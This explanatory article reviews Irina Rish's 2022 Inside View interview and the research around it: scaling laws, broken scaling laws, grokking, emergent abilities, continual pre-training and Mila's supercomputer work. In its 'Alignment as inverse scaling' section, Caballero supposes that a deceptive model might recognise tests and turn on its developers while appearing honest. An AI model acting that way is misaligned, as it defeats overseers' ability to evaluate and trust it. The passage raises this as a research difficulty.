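# Irina Rish's 2022 Inside View interview on scaling, continual learning and AGI alignment

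## The 2022 interview and what Rish meant by AGI

Irina Rish is a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a core member of Mila, the Quebec AI Institute. She holds the Canada Excellence Research Chair in Autonomous AI, and by 2024 her lab had more than forty students, postdocs, interns and collaborators. On 18 October 2022 *The Inside View*, a podcast about existential risk from AI, released an interview with her titled "AGI, Scaling and Alignment". Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that can handle a very wide range of useful tasks, including ones unlike its training data. Scaling means building larger models and giving them more data and more compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run them. Alignment is the work of making AI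 systems act according to human intentions or values.

The host, Michaël Trazzi, named the podcast after a forecasting term. Taking an inside view means predicting from the details of the problem at hand, rather than from how similar cases turned out, which is the outside view. Trazzi wanted people to use the podcast to lay out their inside views on existential risk.

The conversation lasts about an hour and a half. According to Trazzi's timed chapter list for *The Inside View*, it opens with the definition of AGI, the idea that AGI means augmented human intelligence, and "AI parenting" as a way to solve alignment. Rish then discusses the early days of deep learning, general agents, how DeepMind's system Gato changed her expectations, whether truly general AI will arrive in her lifetime, and the least impressive thing that won't happen within five years. She next talks about scaling and the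 workshops she organises on it. The longest chapter, close to nineteen minutes, is about why she does not want to slow AI progress down. The following chapters cover phase transitions (abrupt changes in a model's behaviour as it grows or trains) and whether scale solves continual learning, the problem of acquiring new skills without losing old ones. She discusses her probability of existential risk for under four minutes. The interview ends with Mila's alignment research, where Mila will find compute, and a workshop at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

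This account of the episode is based on those show notes and chapter titles. For Rish's reasoning, it draws on her talks with known dates, mainly her 2024 keynote, *The AI Scaling Revolution and the Future of Intelligence*, which she gave to the Mormon Transhumanist Association eighteen months after the interview.

### From neuroscience to scaling

Before moving to Montreal, Rish worked at IBM on healthcare and on AI that borrows from neuroscience. In December 2021, she discussed continual learning on the podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 123 Irina Rish*), along with her search for alternatives to backpropagation, the standard method for correcting a network's weights from its errors. A biography that accompanied another podcast a year later, *Prof. IRINA RISH*, credits her with 64 patents, more than 80 research papers and a monograph on sparse modelling. Her advice that colleagues stop copying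 the brain's wiring and see what general-purpose networks do when they get bigger is somewhat surprising given this background.

Two publications in 2020 started the change. In January Jared Kaplan, a physicist at Johns Hopkins University who was working with OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* with colleagues. In May OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Rish called the result "quite a revelation". GPT-3 had much the same architecture as GPT-2 and was also trained to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. OpenAI had mainly made it larger, and it could do things that GPT-2 could not.

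Kaplan and colleagues supplied a formula for part of this. They measured a model's loss, a number for its prediction error, where lower is better, and found that it falls as a power law in compute, in model size and in the amount of data, so long as the other two are not the bottleneck. For compute the relation is

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

where C is the compute, C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to their measurements, and the builder splits the compute sensibly between a larger model and longer training. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), which is about 0.89, so 89% of the loss remains. A hundred times the compute leaves 79%, and a thousand times leaves 71%. To halve the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million. Data and parameters give somewhat better returns, with exponents of about 0.095 and 0.076.

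Those are poor returns by most standards, but their regularity impressed people. On logarithmic axes, the formula becomes a straight line with slope −0.05, and some of the lines that Kaplan and colleagues drew held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A lab can therefore train several small models of each design, fit a line to the results, and invest in the design likely to perform best at full size. Rish described scaling laws as an investment tool because even a company with a great deal of compute can waste it in many ways.

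She also pointed out that the idea was older than OpenAI. Corinna Cortes, Vladimir Vapnik and co-authors had seen power laws in much smaller networks in 1994. Joel Hestness, then at the Chinese company Baidu, extended the analysis in 2017 to a far wider range of data sizes, and Jonathan Rosenfeld at MIT found a similar law for model size. Kaplan and colleagues studied data, model size and compute together, shortly before GPT-3 drew wide attention to scaling.

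Rish credits Ethan Caballero, a student she supervised, with introducing the subject of scaling to Mila in early 2020. She remembers the first enthusiasts as a small group, mostly students, in a department that was largely unconvinced. She suspected that some of the hostility came, perhaps subconsciously, from academics who had no hope of affording the hardware. Her list of *Talks and Interviews* shows her own talks moving toward scaling. In July 2021 she gave two tutorials on continual and lifelong learning, on 26 August she spoke at IBM Research on neural scaling laws, and between 25 January and 2 February 2022 she gave a talk called "Towards General and Robust AI at Scale" three times.

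Also in August 2021, a Stanford group led by Percy Liang coined the term "foundation model" for a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Rish takes the metaphor strictly, to mean that somebody still has to build on the model, with a few examples of the task or feedback about what people prefer. Around the same time, she and the Mila students began to organise workshops on scaling, which Trazzi describes as a series aimed at "maximally beneficial AGI". Kaplan, who had just co-founded the AI company Anthropic, called in to one of the early workshops.

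### The definition

In the 2024 keynote, Rish combined two ideas of AGI. The technical one is a system that has learned to generalise, on a large enough scale, to problems far outside its training data. The other, which she borrowed from OpenAI and admitted was "not technical", is an autonomous system that can handle many useful tasks, "like all economically valuable work".

Generalisation is central to what Rish meant by AGI, and she traced it back to ordinary statistics. A statistician fits a curve to some points and extends it to the next point, assuming the new point comes from the same source. Machine learning does this with far messier data, and often fails when the source changes. Her example was an image classifier that recognises cows on grass but misclassifies a cow on a beach, because the network relied on the background, which was easier to learn than the animal. She compared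 such networks to lazy students who study to the test. Her lab spent several years on methods to prevent this, including extensions of invariant risk minimisation, a technique that looks for features that stay predictive across several environments.

Then large models arrived and, in her words, "kind of solved it". A few minutes later she said more cautiously that the old problems were "if not solved" then greatly advanced, which is easier to defend. A model trained on billions of images, including cows on beaches, in snow and in cartoons, may do well on the beach photograph because it is no longer outside the training data. That is a real improvement in classifying cows, but it is weaker evidence for generalisation in Rish's sense, where the task itself should be new.

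Rish suggested how the stronger kind of AGI might come about. The skills the world calls for may all be combinations of a limited set of elementary procedures, much as a handful of principal components can approximate a complicated table of data. An agent that kept learning would collect these procedures one by one. Rish thinks AGI happens once the agent has them all and can recombine them to do "more or less well pretty much anything". She offered this as an analogy and said that one can only hope the set is finite. If it isn't, or if recombining the procedures is itself the difficult part, an agent could keep collecting skills indefinitely without becoming general.

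OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Caballero used nearly the same words when he first appeared on The Inside View earlier in 2022. Rish's paraphrase leaves out *outperform*. Her AGI need not beat the human champion at chess or Go, but it should be able to learn both games, take up the violin and go out to buy groceries, as a person can. Her definition therefore requires less skill at any one task than OpenAI's, but more ability to learn new ones.

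Rish already emphasised autonomy and usefulness in December 2023, when she said in *Complex Systems View of Large-Scale AI systems* that her programme's goal was broad systems that do useful things without people having to "babysit them". She added that when the programme began four years earlier, everyone had been excited about building AGI as soon as possible and talked about safety much less. The 2022 interview seems to have also presented AGI as a way to extend people, as its second topic, "AGI means augmented human intelligence", suggests. That idea is slightly in tension with an agent that needs no supervision. The two are compatible if the autonomous agent works for somebody, but then much depends on alignment.

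### Gato

DeepMind announced Gato in May 2022, five months before the interview. Scott Reed and colleagues trained a single network on text, images, video games and robot control, and described it in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted words, image patches, button presses and the forces on a robot's joints into sequences of tokens, the units that a language model processes and predicts. With one set of weights, Gato could caption a picture, hold a conversation, play an Atari game or stack blocks with a robot arm, and the context determined which kind of output it produced.

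Reed and colleagues trained Gato on 604 control tasks, mostly using recordings of specialist agents. On more than 450 of them, it reached at least half the expert's score, where zero is random play. Half an expert's score is often not very good, and a specialist system would usually have done better. But Gato had only about 1.2 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as GPT-3.

Trazzi gave "How Irina updated from Gato" a chapter of about four minutes. The reason for the update can be inferred fairly easily. Gato was multitask in the way Rish's definition requires, used a generic architecture with no task-specific machinery, and was small. Anyone who already believed in straight-line scaling trends would have wondered what a model a hundred times larger could do.

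By 2024 she was using Gato to make a different point. Gato had been trained on a fixed mixture of data. Rish answered "Not really" to the question of whether she should remix the data and start from scratch to add another game or language. She would rather keep training a good existing model, which raises the old problem that networks forget. By her definition, then, Gato had the breadth but lacked the capacity to go on learning.

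### The bitter lesson

Rish's case for preferring generic architectures comes from *The Bitter Lesson*, a short 2019 essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that seventy years of AI research had shown general methods that use computation to be the most effective by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into their systems, which helped for a while, until simpler methods with more compute overtook them. Rules learned from data replaced hand-written rules, deep learning replaced hand-designed features for speech and images, and massive search replaced expert chess knowledge. Rish said the lesson is bitter because researchers and reviewers at the top conferences love sophisticated algorithms, even though a clever method that gets a paper accepted this year may have no users in ten years.

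Rish therefore advised researchers to plot how each method improves with more data and compute, since the ranking may reverse. A typical machine-learning paper instead compares methods in a table, on one benchmark of one size. Her example was image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small filters all over an image. This design imitates part of the visual system and assumes that a feature means the same thing wherever it occurs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and has to learn from data how they relate. Rish said the convolutional network performs better with little data, but the transformer overtakes it with a lot of data. She explained this in Bayesian terms. Someone with little evidence needs a good prior, a sensible assumption to start from, but with nearly unlimited evidence the prior matters little, and a bad one only makes learning take longer.

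The first half of this has good support. Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google, who introduced the vision transformer in 2020, found that it fell a few percentage points short of comparable convolutional networks when trained on the 1.3 million images of the ImageNet collection, but pulled ahead when trained on 300 million. The second half is less well supported than Rish made it sound. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and got results on a par with those of vision transformers that had used similar amounts of compute. This tie fits her Bayesian explanation better than a win for transformers would, because a prior that was roughly right should end up neither helping nor hurting. It still counts in favour of generic methods, which do as well without anyone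 having to guess the right assumption first, but it doesn't show that built-in assumptions become a handicap.

Rish still saw a use for biology in AI. She thought copying the brain's finished structures, as convolutional networks do with its layout, was the wrong approach, and was more interested in the constraints under which those structures evolved. She pointed out that whales and elephants probably have larger networks than humans do, so "scale is not exactly everything you need"; how a system scales must matter too. She also noted that a GPT-style network sits idle until it receives input, whereas a brain is active even in sleep, and wondered whether AI would do better as a dynamical system that is always active. In *AI & Scale*, a June 2025 talk for the Foresight Institute, she went over the same history and also argued for moving beyond transformers to brain-inspired dynamical systems.

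## Predicting what larger models will do

Two chapters of the 2022 interview, on scaling beyond power laws and on phase transitions, concern the same weakness in the power laws of the early scaling papers. A falling power law drops more and more slowly, and it never turns back up or speeds up after a slow start. A model's loss on ordinary text mostly follows such a curve, but its skill at a particular task, which is what people want to know about, often doesn't.

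GPT-3's arithmetic was the famous early case of a sudden jump in ability. Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI trained the model in eight sizes. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, got fewer than a tenth of three-digit additions right, while the largest, with 175 billion, got about 80%. Both were trained on the same amount of text, so the larger one used about thirteen times the compute. The formula of Kaplan and colleagues predicts that this increase lowers the loss by only about 12%, which gives no indication of the jump in addition.

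Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found a different sort of failure, called double descent. As networks grow, their error on unseen examples can fall, rise for a while, and then fall again. The rise happens around the size where a network can only just fit its training data. Grokking happens as training time grows. It is a sudden jump to good performance on unseen examples long after a model has fitted its training examples. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI saw it in 2022 in a small network learning division modulo 97. The network answered nearly all its training examples correctly within a thousand steps, but took close to a million to do as well on new ones.

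### A power law with bends

In October 2022, the month of the interview, Rish and three co-authors proposed a formula for all these shapes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, borrowed it from astrophysics, where researchers use it for physical quantities that follow one power law up to some point and another beyond it. On logarithmic axes it looks like several straight segments with smooth bends between them:

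y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ₌₁ⁿ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here x is the quantity that grows, such as parameters, training examples or training steps, and y is the measured result, such as an error rate. The constant a is the level y approaches as x grows, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the steepness of the first segment. Each of the n breaks adds three constants: dᵢ is the value of x where the break occurs, cᵢ is the change in steepness there, and fᵢ determines how gradual the bend is, with small values giving a sharp corner. With no breaks, the formula reduces to an ordinary power law plus a constant.

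With one break, the bracket has almost no effect while x is far below d₁, because (x/d₁)^(1/f₁) is almost zero and the bracket is about 1. Once x is far above d₁, the 1 is negligible, and raising the remaining term to the power −c₁·f₁ cancels f₁ and leaves (x/d₁)^(−c₁). The curve therefore falls with exponent c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. If c₁ is negative enough, the curve rises after the break, and a second break can bring it down again, which gives double descent.

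Suppose a = 0, c₀ = 0.1, c₁ = 0.3, d₁ = 10^6 and f₁ = 0.1. The straight line extends the first segment as if there were no break.

| x | Straight line | Broken law |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 | 0.316b | 0.316b |
| 10^6 | 0.251b | 0.246b |
| 10^7 | 0.200b | 0.100b |
| 10^8 | 0.158b | 0.040b |

At x = 10^8, the broken law gives about a quarter of the error that the straight line does. The straight line doesn't reach that error until x = 10^14, a million times larger.

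With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit to existing data proves very little. Caballero and colleagues acknowledged this and tested extrapolation instead. They fitted the formula to results at small x, predicted the results at larger x, and compared its errors with those of four older formulas, M1 to M4. M1 is a pure power law and M2 adds a constant. M3 also allows a stretch near chance level before improvement begins. M4, from Ibrahim Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, ties the curve to both the chance level and the best achievable level. On linear axes, the first three cannot represent improvement that speeds up after a slow start, and none of the four can represent a curve that reverses direction.

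The new formula extrapolated best on 50 of the 72 image classification curves, while the runner-up, M4, was best on 10. It was also best on 15 of the 20 language curves, and no rival was best on more than two. Caballero and colleagues measured root mean squared log error, which for small values is roughly the proportional error. For one large network classifying photographs after ten examples of each category, the pure power law was off by about 13% and the new formula by less than 1%.

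The broken power law could also be much less accurate than the pure one. On Caltech101, a small collection of object photographs, the pure power law had the lower error on five of the six curves for MLP-Mixers, a family of image networks. On one of those five, its error was 0.083, compared with 0.193 for the broken law. So the broken law is better on average, but a forecaster with a single curve can't assume it will be better on that one.

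### Breaks that lie ahead

The main objection is that data from below a break may not reveal it. In the worked example, a researcher who stopped at x = 500,000, halfway to the break, would find the two curves 0.003% apart, a difference that ordinary variation between training runs would hide.

Caballero and colleagues encountered the problem with four-digit addition. They trained a very small transformer on sets of between 144 and 1,008 sums, averaged more than a thousand runs at each size, and found a sharp break at about 415 sums. Their forecast worked only when the fitted data included training sets of at least 720 sums, well past the break. Even in a simulated ideal case with infinitely many runs and no noise, they needed data up to 415 sums. They concluded that a sharp break limits how early anyone can forecast what follows, however many runs they average. If another sharp break lies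 far enough beyond the data, no known method can predict the curve after it.

This position is more modest than the one Caballero took a few months earlier. In The Inside View's *Ethan Caballero On Why Scale is All You Need*, he mentioned a paper by Anthropic researchers on how unpredictable large models' abilities are, and said he didn't believe it. The addition experiment supports the Anthropic researchers more than he seems to have expected. The experiment also affects how to read the win rates above. Most of the curves in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* have a break among the fitted points, so the tests mainly show how well the formula extrapolates after a break that is already visible.

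A second worry is the number of constants. A curve with one break has six, while its rivals have two to five, and a flexible curve is easy to fit wrongly when there are few points. Testing on larger scales left out of the fit is a fair defence, and Caballero and colleagues also suggest choosing the number of breaks by checking against the largest of the available points. But GPT-3 has only eight sizes, so holding out the largest leaves seven points to fit six constants. Caballero and colleagues showed tasks where seven were enough, but said that for many others the results vary too much from run to run. They added that organisations with more compute can collect more points, and so may be able to predict further ahead than universities.

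Later work on forecasting task performance has been discouraging. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), by Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho, reanalysed existing results and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. Small changes to an experiment could completely alter the shape of the curve. The paper tested simple trends rather than the broken law, but a curve whose shape depends on the experimental set-up is hard for any formula to predict.

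### Early signs of grokking

In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023), Pascal Notsawo, Rish and colleagues looked for other signs in the training run that might predict grokking when the error curve gives no warning. Grokking occurs only under some training settings, and finding them by trial and error is slow because each trial needs a very long run. The researchers trained small networks on algorithmic tasks such as modular arithmetic and examined the loss over the first few epochs, or passes through the training data. When the loss oscillated in a certain way early on, the network usually grokked much later. To detect these oscillations automatically, they split the loss curve into frequencies with a Fourier transform and measured the strength of the low frequencies.

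A high learning rate, meaning large corrections at each step, can make the loss oscillate more without leading to grokking. Notsawo and colleagues suggested that networks that do grok may be crossing a long valley in the loss landscape, the surface that gives the loss for every setting of the weights. The valley is almost flat in most directions and very steep in a few, so the weights bounce between its sides while moving slowly along the bottom.

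This is a forecast made before the event, which the broken law could not provide for addition. But it predicts only whether a small network will eventually master a task that the researcher chose and can score. A company training a large language model wants to know which abilities will appear, including ones that nobody thought to test.

### Are the jumps real?

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google called an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, large models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extending the small models' results. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the apparent jump in ability between small and large models often comes from how researchers score the answers.

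If an answer has five digits and a model gets each one right with probability p, a metric that accepts only perfect answers gives a score of p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the score jumps from 3% to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic by GPT-3 family models on the number of wrong symbols instead, and the improvement looked gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under just two metrics.

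That accounts for many of the jumps, though probably not all. Caballero and colleagues found two breaks when they plotted performance on addition against training steps, even though they measured cross-entropy, which gives partial credit and changes smoothly. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays near chance until a model's loss drops below a threshold, even under smooth metrics. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* uses "emergent" broadly, for any curve with at least one break, which includes nearly every curve in the paper.

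Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, the practical problem of prediction remains. People who want to know when a model will be able to break into a computer care about complete success, because an attack that is 80% correct usually fails. A smooth metric helps them only if they know in advance which metric to track and how its scores relate to complete success.

### Alignment as inverse scaling

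Caballero told Trazzi that "all alignment is inverse scaling problems". Inverse scaling normally means that a model gets worse at something as it grows. When Trazzi asked about this, Caballero widened the term to cover anything that doesn't improve steadily with compute, data and parameters. He was interested in downstream performance, on tasks people care about, rather than the upstream loss that training reduces directly. He said people use "capabilities" for the downstream results that improve steadily and "alignment" for most of the others.

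His two main examples were thought experiments. Models might become easier to interpret and control for a long time, then harder once they are superintelligent. He thought image models were becoming more interpretable at the time because their internal concepts made more sense to people. But a superintelligent model might use concepts that people can't follow, just as dogs can't follow calculus. In terms of the broken law, the curve would reverse direction at a break that no model has reached yet.

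This definition of alignment is arguably imprecise. It would count double descent in machine translation as an alignment problem and exclude an honesty score that rose steadily with scale. The idea is more useful as advice to plot a safety method's effect against scale and extrapolate, since a method that works on small models may stop working on large ones. When Trazzi asked whether better scaling formulas would simply speed up AI, Caballero replied that without them, alignment researchers couldn't tell whether their fixes would still work at a trillion parameters.

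Caballero also raised the biggest difficulty, which he credited to the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. Extrapolating a curve requires something to measure, and nobody knows which test would expose a deceptive model that is waiting for a chance to turn on its developers. An honest model and a deceptive one that recognises the test could produce the same rising curve. Caballero mentioned the hope that interpretability research would find the circuits responsible for deception inside the network, which would provide a measurement that a better curve-fitting formula can't.

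### Is scale all you need?

The title of Caballero's interview comes from a slogan that an intern at Mila had put on a shirt. According to Caballero, Rish had more shirts made and was selling them to fund future scaling. He took the slogan fairly literally, and expected whoever found the best way to pay for supercomputers to win the race to AGI.

By 2025 forecasters had reasons to stop using compute as their main guide. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used past data to test six ways of predicting how well AI agents would do. One that did well uses a straight line to predict a model's general rating from its release date, then an S-shaped curve to convert that rating into a benchmark score. Predictions made directly from compute within one family of models would be too low, because they miss the better algorithms that arrive with new families. But trends over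 time can also change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time labs turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers.

The trend in loss has also bent. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, and that other methods mainly put it to use. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight segments to the figures, with the loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast, afterwards. Extending the 2022–2025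 trend would have badly underestimated the fall in 2026. Because the loss is plotted by date, the faster fall could come from more compute, better methods or both. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) welcomes the data and asks for the same plot against training compute, which would help to separate the two causes.

Jared Kaplan, whose power laws had started much of this work, replied in December as Anthropic's chief science officer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But loss doesn't capture the effect of the later stage of reinforcement learning. The Japanese news site oaoage listed his examples in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the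 same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but also a lower score, 137 against 149.

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 operations, a limit roughly three hundred times the compute used to train GPT-3. In a LessWrong discussion, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the strongest models may have used more, since Anthropic said only "most". Even so, some of the models under the limit advanced the frontier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever has the largest supercomputer wins the race.

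How much of this counts against scale depends on whether better data is considered an algorithmic improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of yearly public datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they made training about 44 times as efficient over six years, a gain of a little under twofold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Anson Ho and colleagues, compared actual models on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency rose around sixfold a year.

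Part of the gap may be due to size. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations, and some improvements help only in much larger runs. The transformer's lead over the LSTM, the older design for language, grows with scale, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) used invented numbers to illustrate a technique that saves about a tenth of the compute in a small run and three quarters of it in a run 100,000 times larger. Patel and Han likewise thought that the main achievement of better designs was making very large training runs possible. It is hard to decide whether to credit such a technique's savings to algorithms or to scale.

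Finding the algorithms also takes compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. On that assumption, doubling the compute for experiments with the same staff gives about 37% more progress. The exponents are rough guesses, but Kaplan agrees with the general point, calling compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

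So the slogan is wrong if it means that labs could have kept GPT-3's recipe and just made it bigger. Rish's own version, that researchers should prefer general methods that keep improving with more compute, holds up much better, and her June 2025 talk covered two changes to the recipe. One was DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla result, which corrected how Kaplan and colleagues had divided compute between model size and data. As Caballero described it, a billionfold increase in compute under the earlier rule meant a model a million times larger but only a thousand times more data, whereas under Chinchilla's rule the two grow equally. The other change was letting models such as OpenAI's o1 compute for longer before they answer, a form of scaling that the original laws did not cover.

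## Continual learning and open models on public supercomputers

The scaling laws describe one long training run with all the data available at the start, whereas in continual learning the data keep arriving and change over time. Rish taught a course on continual learning in Montreal in the winters of 2020 and 2021, then stopped so that she could teach neural scaling laws, as she told Brain Inspired. One chapter of the interview discusses whether scale solves continual learning, and so whether her new subject had made her old one unnecessary.

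### Why networks forget

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains on new data. A model with two weights is enough to produce it. Suppose the model multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results:

output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Task A requires an output of 2 when both inputs are 1. Training raises both weights equally from zero and stops at w₁ = w₂ = 1. Task B requires an output of 3 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0. Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now gets task B right, but its output on task A has risen from 2 to 4.

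The model could have solved both tasks with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1. Training on B alone did not reach this solution because B's data contain no information about A. Replay, which mixes some of A's examples into the training on B, would reach it. The problem would also not have arisen if A had used only the first input and B only the second.

That last case suggests why larger models might forget less. In 2022 Vinay Ramasesh and colleagues found that pre-trained networks forget less as they get bigger, possibly because their internal representations of different things overlap less. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Rish's lab, cites this result as a reason for optimism. It also cites a 2022 experiment by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues in which wide networks forgot less than deep ones with the same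 number of parameters, which means the number of parameters can't be the whole explanation.

In December 2021, Rish thought a large enough model with varied enough training data would eventually cover any fixed set of tasks, and forgetting would stop mattering. But if the stream of tasks grew forever, she thought the model might "hit the wall" and need to expand itself. She wanted to know how fast a model's capacity grows relative to the complexity of the tasks still to come. She called continual learning the ultimate test for anything described as AGI. Besides avoiding forgetting, she wanted models to use old knowledge to learn new tasks more easily and, ideally, new knowledge to improve on old tasks.

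### Time on Summit

Testing this on large models required more compute than universities had. In the 2024 keynote, Rish recalled that most academics had been happy with a few GPUs, the chips used for training. She also said that when she invited Jared Kaplan to join an application for time on Frontier, a US government supercomputer with about 40,000 GPUs, he thanked her and said Anthropic already had some.

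Physicists had been applying for time on public supercomputers for years, but Rish said most AI researchers didn't know they could. Her group applied to the INCITE programme, through which the US Department of Energy gives researchers time on its largest computers. The group submitted its proposal in June 2022 and received the award that autumn, so the interview's chapter on Mila's compute was probably about this application.

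The keynote transcript mistakenly gives the size of the award as roughly six million "GPUs", but the Summit supercomputer in Tennessee had fewer than 28,000. The official list of awards from INCITE (2024) gives it as 990,000 node-hours on Summit, or about nine days of the whole machine. Each node had six V100 GPUs, so the award came to 5.94 million GPU-hours, the same figure that Stella Biderman of EleutherAI gave in *INCITE 2023 Award*. The award was large but not unusual, as a particle physics project and a study of how fluids mix each received a million node-hours on Summit in the same round.

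The original partners included EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open language models; LAION, a non-profit known for its open image datasets; the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany; the Tokyo Institute of Technology; and IBM. According to *INCITE Project*, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models joined in 2023. The plan was to train models on many kinds of data, publish them, and develop them into "adaptive, continually learning systems".

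The best-known results are two language models, RedPajama-INCITE 3B and 7B, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. The team trained them in April and May 2023 with Together, a company that works on open models. Each model was trained on a trillion tokens of a public dataset that Together and its partners had assembled by following Meta's description of the training data for its LLaMA models. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training the 7B model took about 13% of the compute used for GPT-3.

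*RedPajama 7B now available, instruct model outperforms all open 7B models* (Together, 2023) reports results on HELM, Stanford's collection of language tests. The version tuned to follow instructions scored 2 to 9 points higher than LLaMA-7B and two other open models of that size, Falcon and MPT. LLaMA-7B had no such tuning, so the untuned RedPajama model is a fairer comparison, and it scored 4 points below LLaMA-7B and 1.3 below the other two. Together thought this was partly due to the V100 hardware, which could train only in a 16-bit number format that forced the team to use a lower learning rate. Relying on an older public machine may therefore have lowered the model's quality as well as slowed its training.

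The same allocation supported several other projects described in CERC-AAI Lab's *Projects*, including Robin, a family of models that take an image and text and generate text, and Lag-Llama, which forecasts time series such as electricity demand. Lag-Llama is much smaller, with about 2.5 million parameters. Kashif Rasul, Arjun Ashok and colleagues reported that it forecast reasonably well on datasets it had not been trained on, and that it was the best method on average after some fine-tuning on those datasets. Rish called it the first open-source foundation model for time series.

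RedPajama was fully open, with its weights, code, data and ten training snapshots available. The strongest open models now come from companies, mainly Chinese ones, which usually release the weights but not the data. At the end of 2026, these models are some months behind the best closed ones. That gap is much smaller than most academics would have expected in 2022, but publicly funded supercomputers did little to narrow it.

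### Updating instead of retraining

Rish joked that RedPajama had been "state of art, well, for a week". She concluded that open-source groups should build on each other's models instead of training from scratch. This approach, called continual pre-training, updates an existing foundation model with a large new dataset. She also proposed it as a solution to Gato's fixed mixture of data.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested a simple three-step recipe on models with 405 million and about 10 billion parameters. They trained each model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, then updated it with 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection. In a separate test, they updated only the smaller model, using 200 billion tokens of German web pages instead of SlimPajama.

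1. Raise the learning rate again. The rate normally climbs quickly to a peak and then falls slowly, in this case from 0.0003 to 0.00003, so a finished model is left with a low rate and picks up new data poorly. Ibrahim and colleagues brought it back to the peak over the first 1% of the update. Making this climb longer or shorter hardly mattered.
2. Lower it again. The rate falls along the same curve as before and reaches its minimum as the new data run out. Models that stayed at the high rate learned the new data less well.
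3. Replay old data. For the English update, 5% of every batch came from the Pile, and for the German one 25%. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers removed an equal amount of new data, so that replay used no extra compute.

The comparison was with a model trained from scratch on the old and new data together.

| Loss | 405M, English | 405M, German | 10B, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old data, before the update | 2.17 | 2.17 | 1.75 |
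| Old data, after an update without replay | 2.44 | 3.56 | 1.98 |
| Old data, after an update with replay | 2.23 | 2.33 | 1.79 |
| Average of old and new data, with replay | 2.37 | 1.75 | 1.89 |
| Average of old and new data, retrained from scratch | 2.35 | 1.75 | 1.87 |

Without replay, learning German badly damaged the model's English. Replaying even 1% of the old data reduced the English loss from 3.56 to 2.83, and replaying 25% removed nearly all of the damage. Learning English first also helped the model learn German, which was some of the transfer Rish wanted. Without replay, that model reached a German loss of 1.11, compared with 1.17 for a model trained only on German.

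The English update used half as much compute as retraining, and the German update used two fifths as much. The saving would grow with every update. If ten equal batches of data arrive in turn, retraining on everything each time means processing 55 batches' worth, while continual pre-training processes ten. It is unclear whether quality would hold up through ten updates, because Ibrahim and colleagues mostly studied a single update and trained each model only once.

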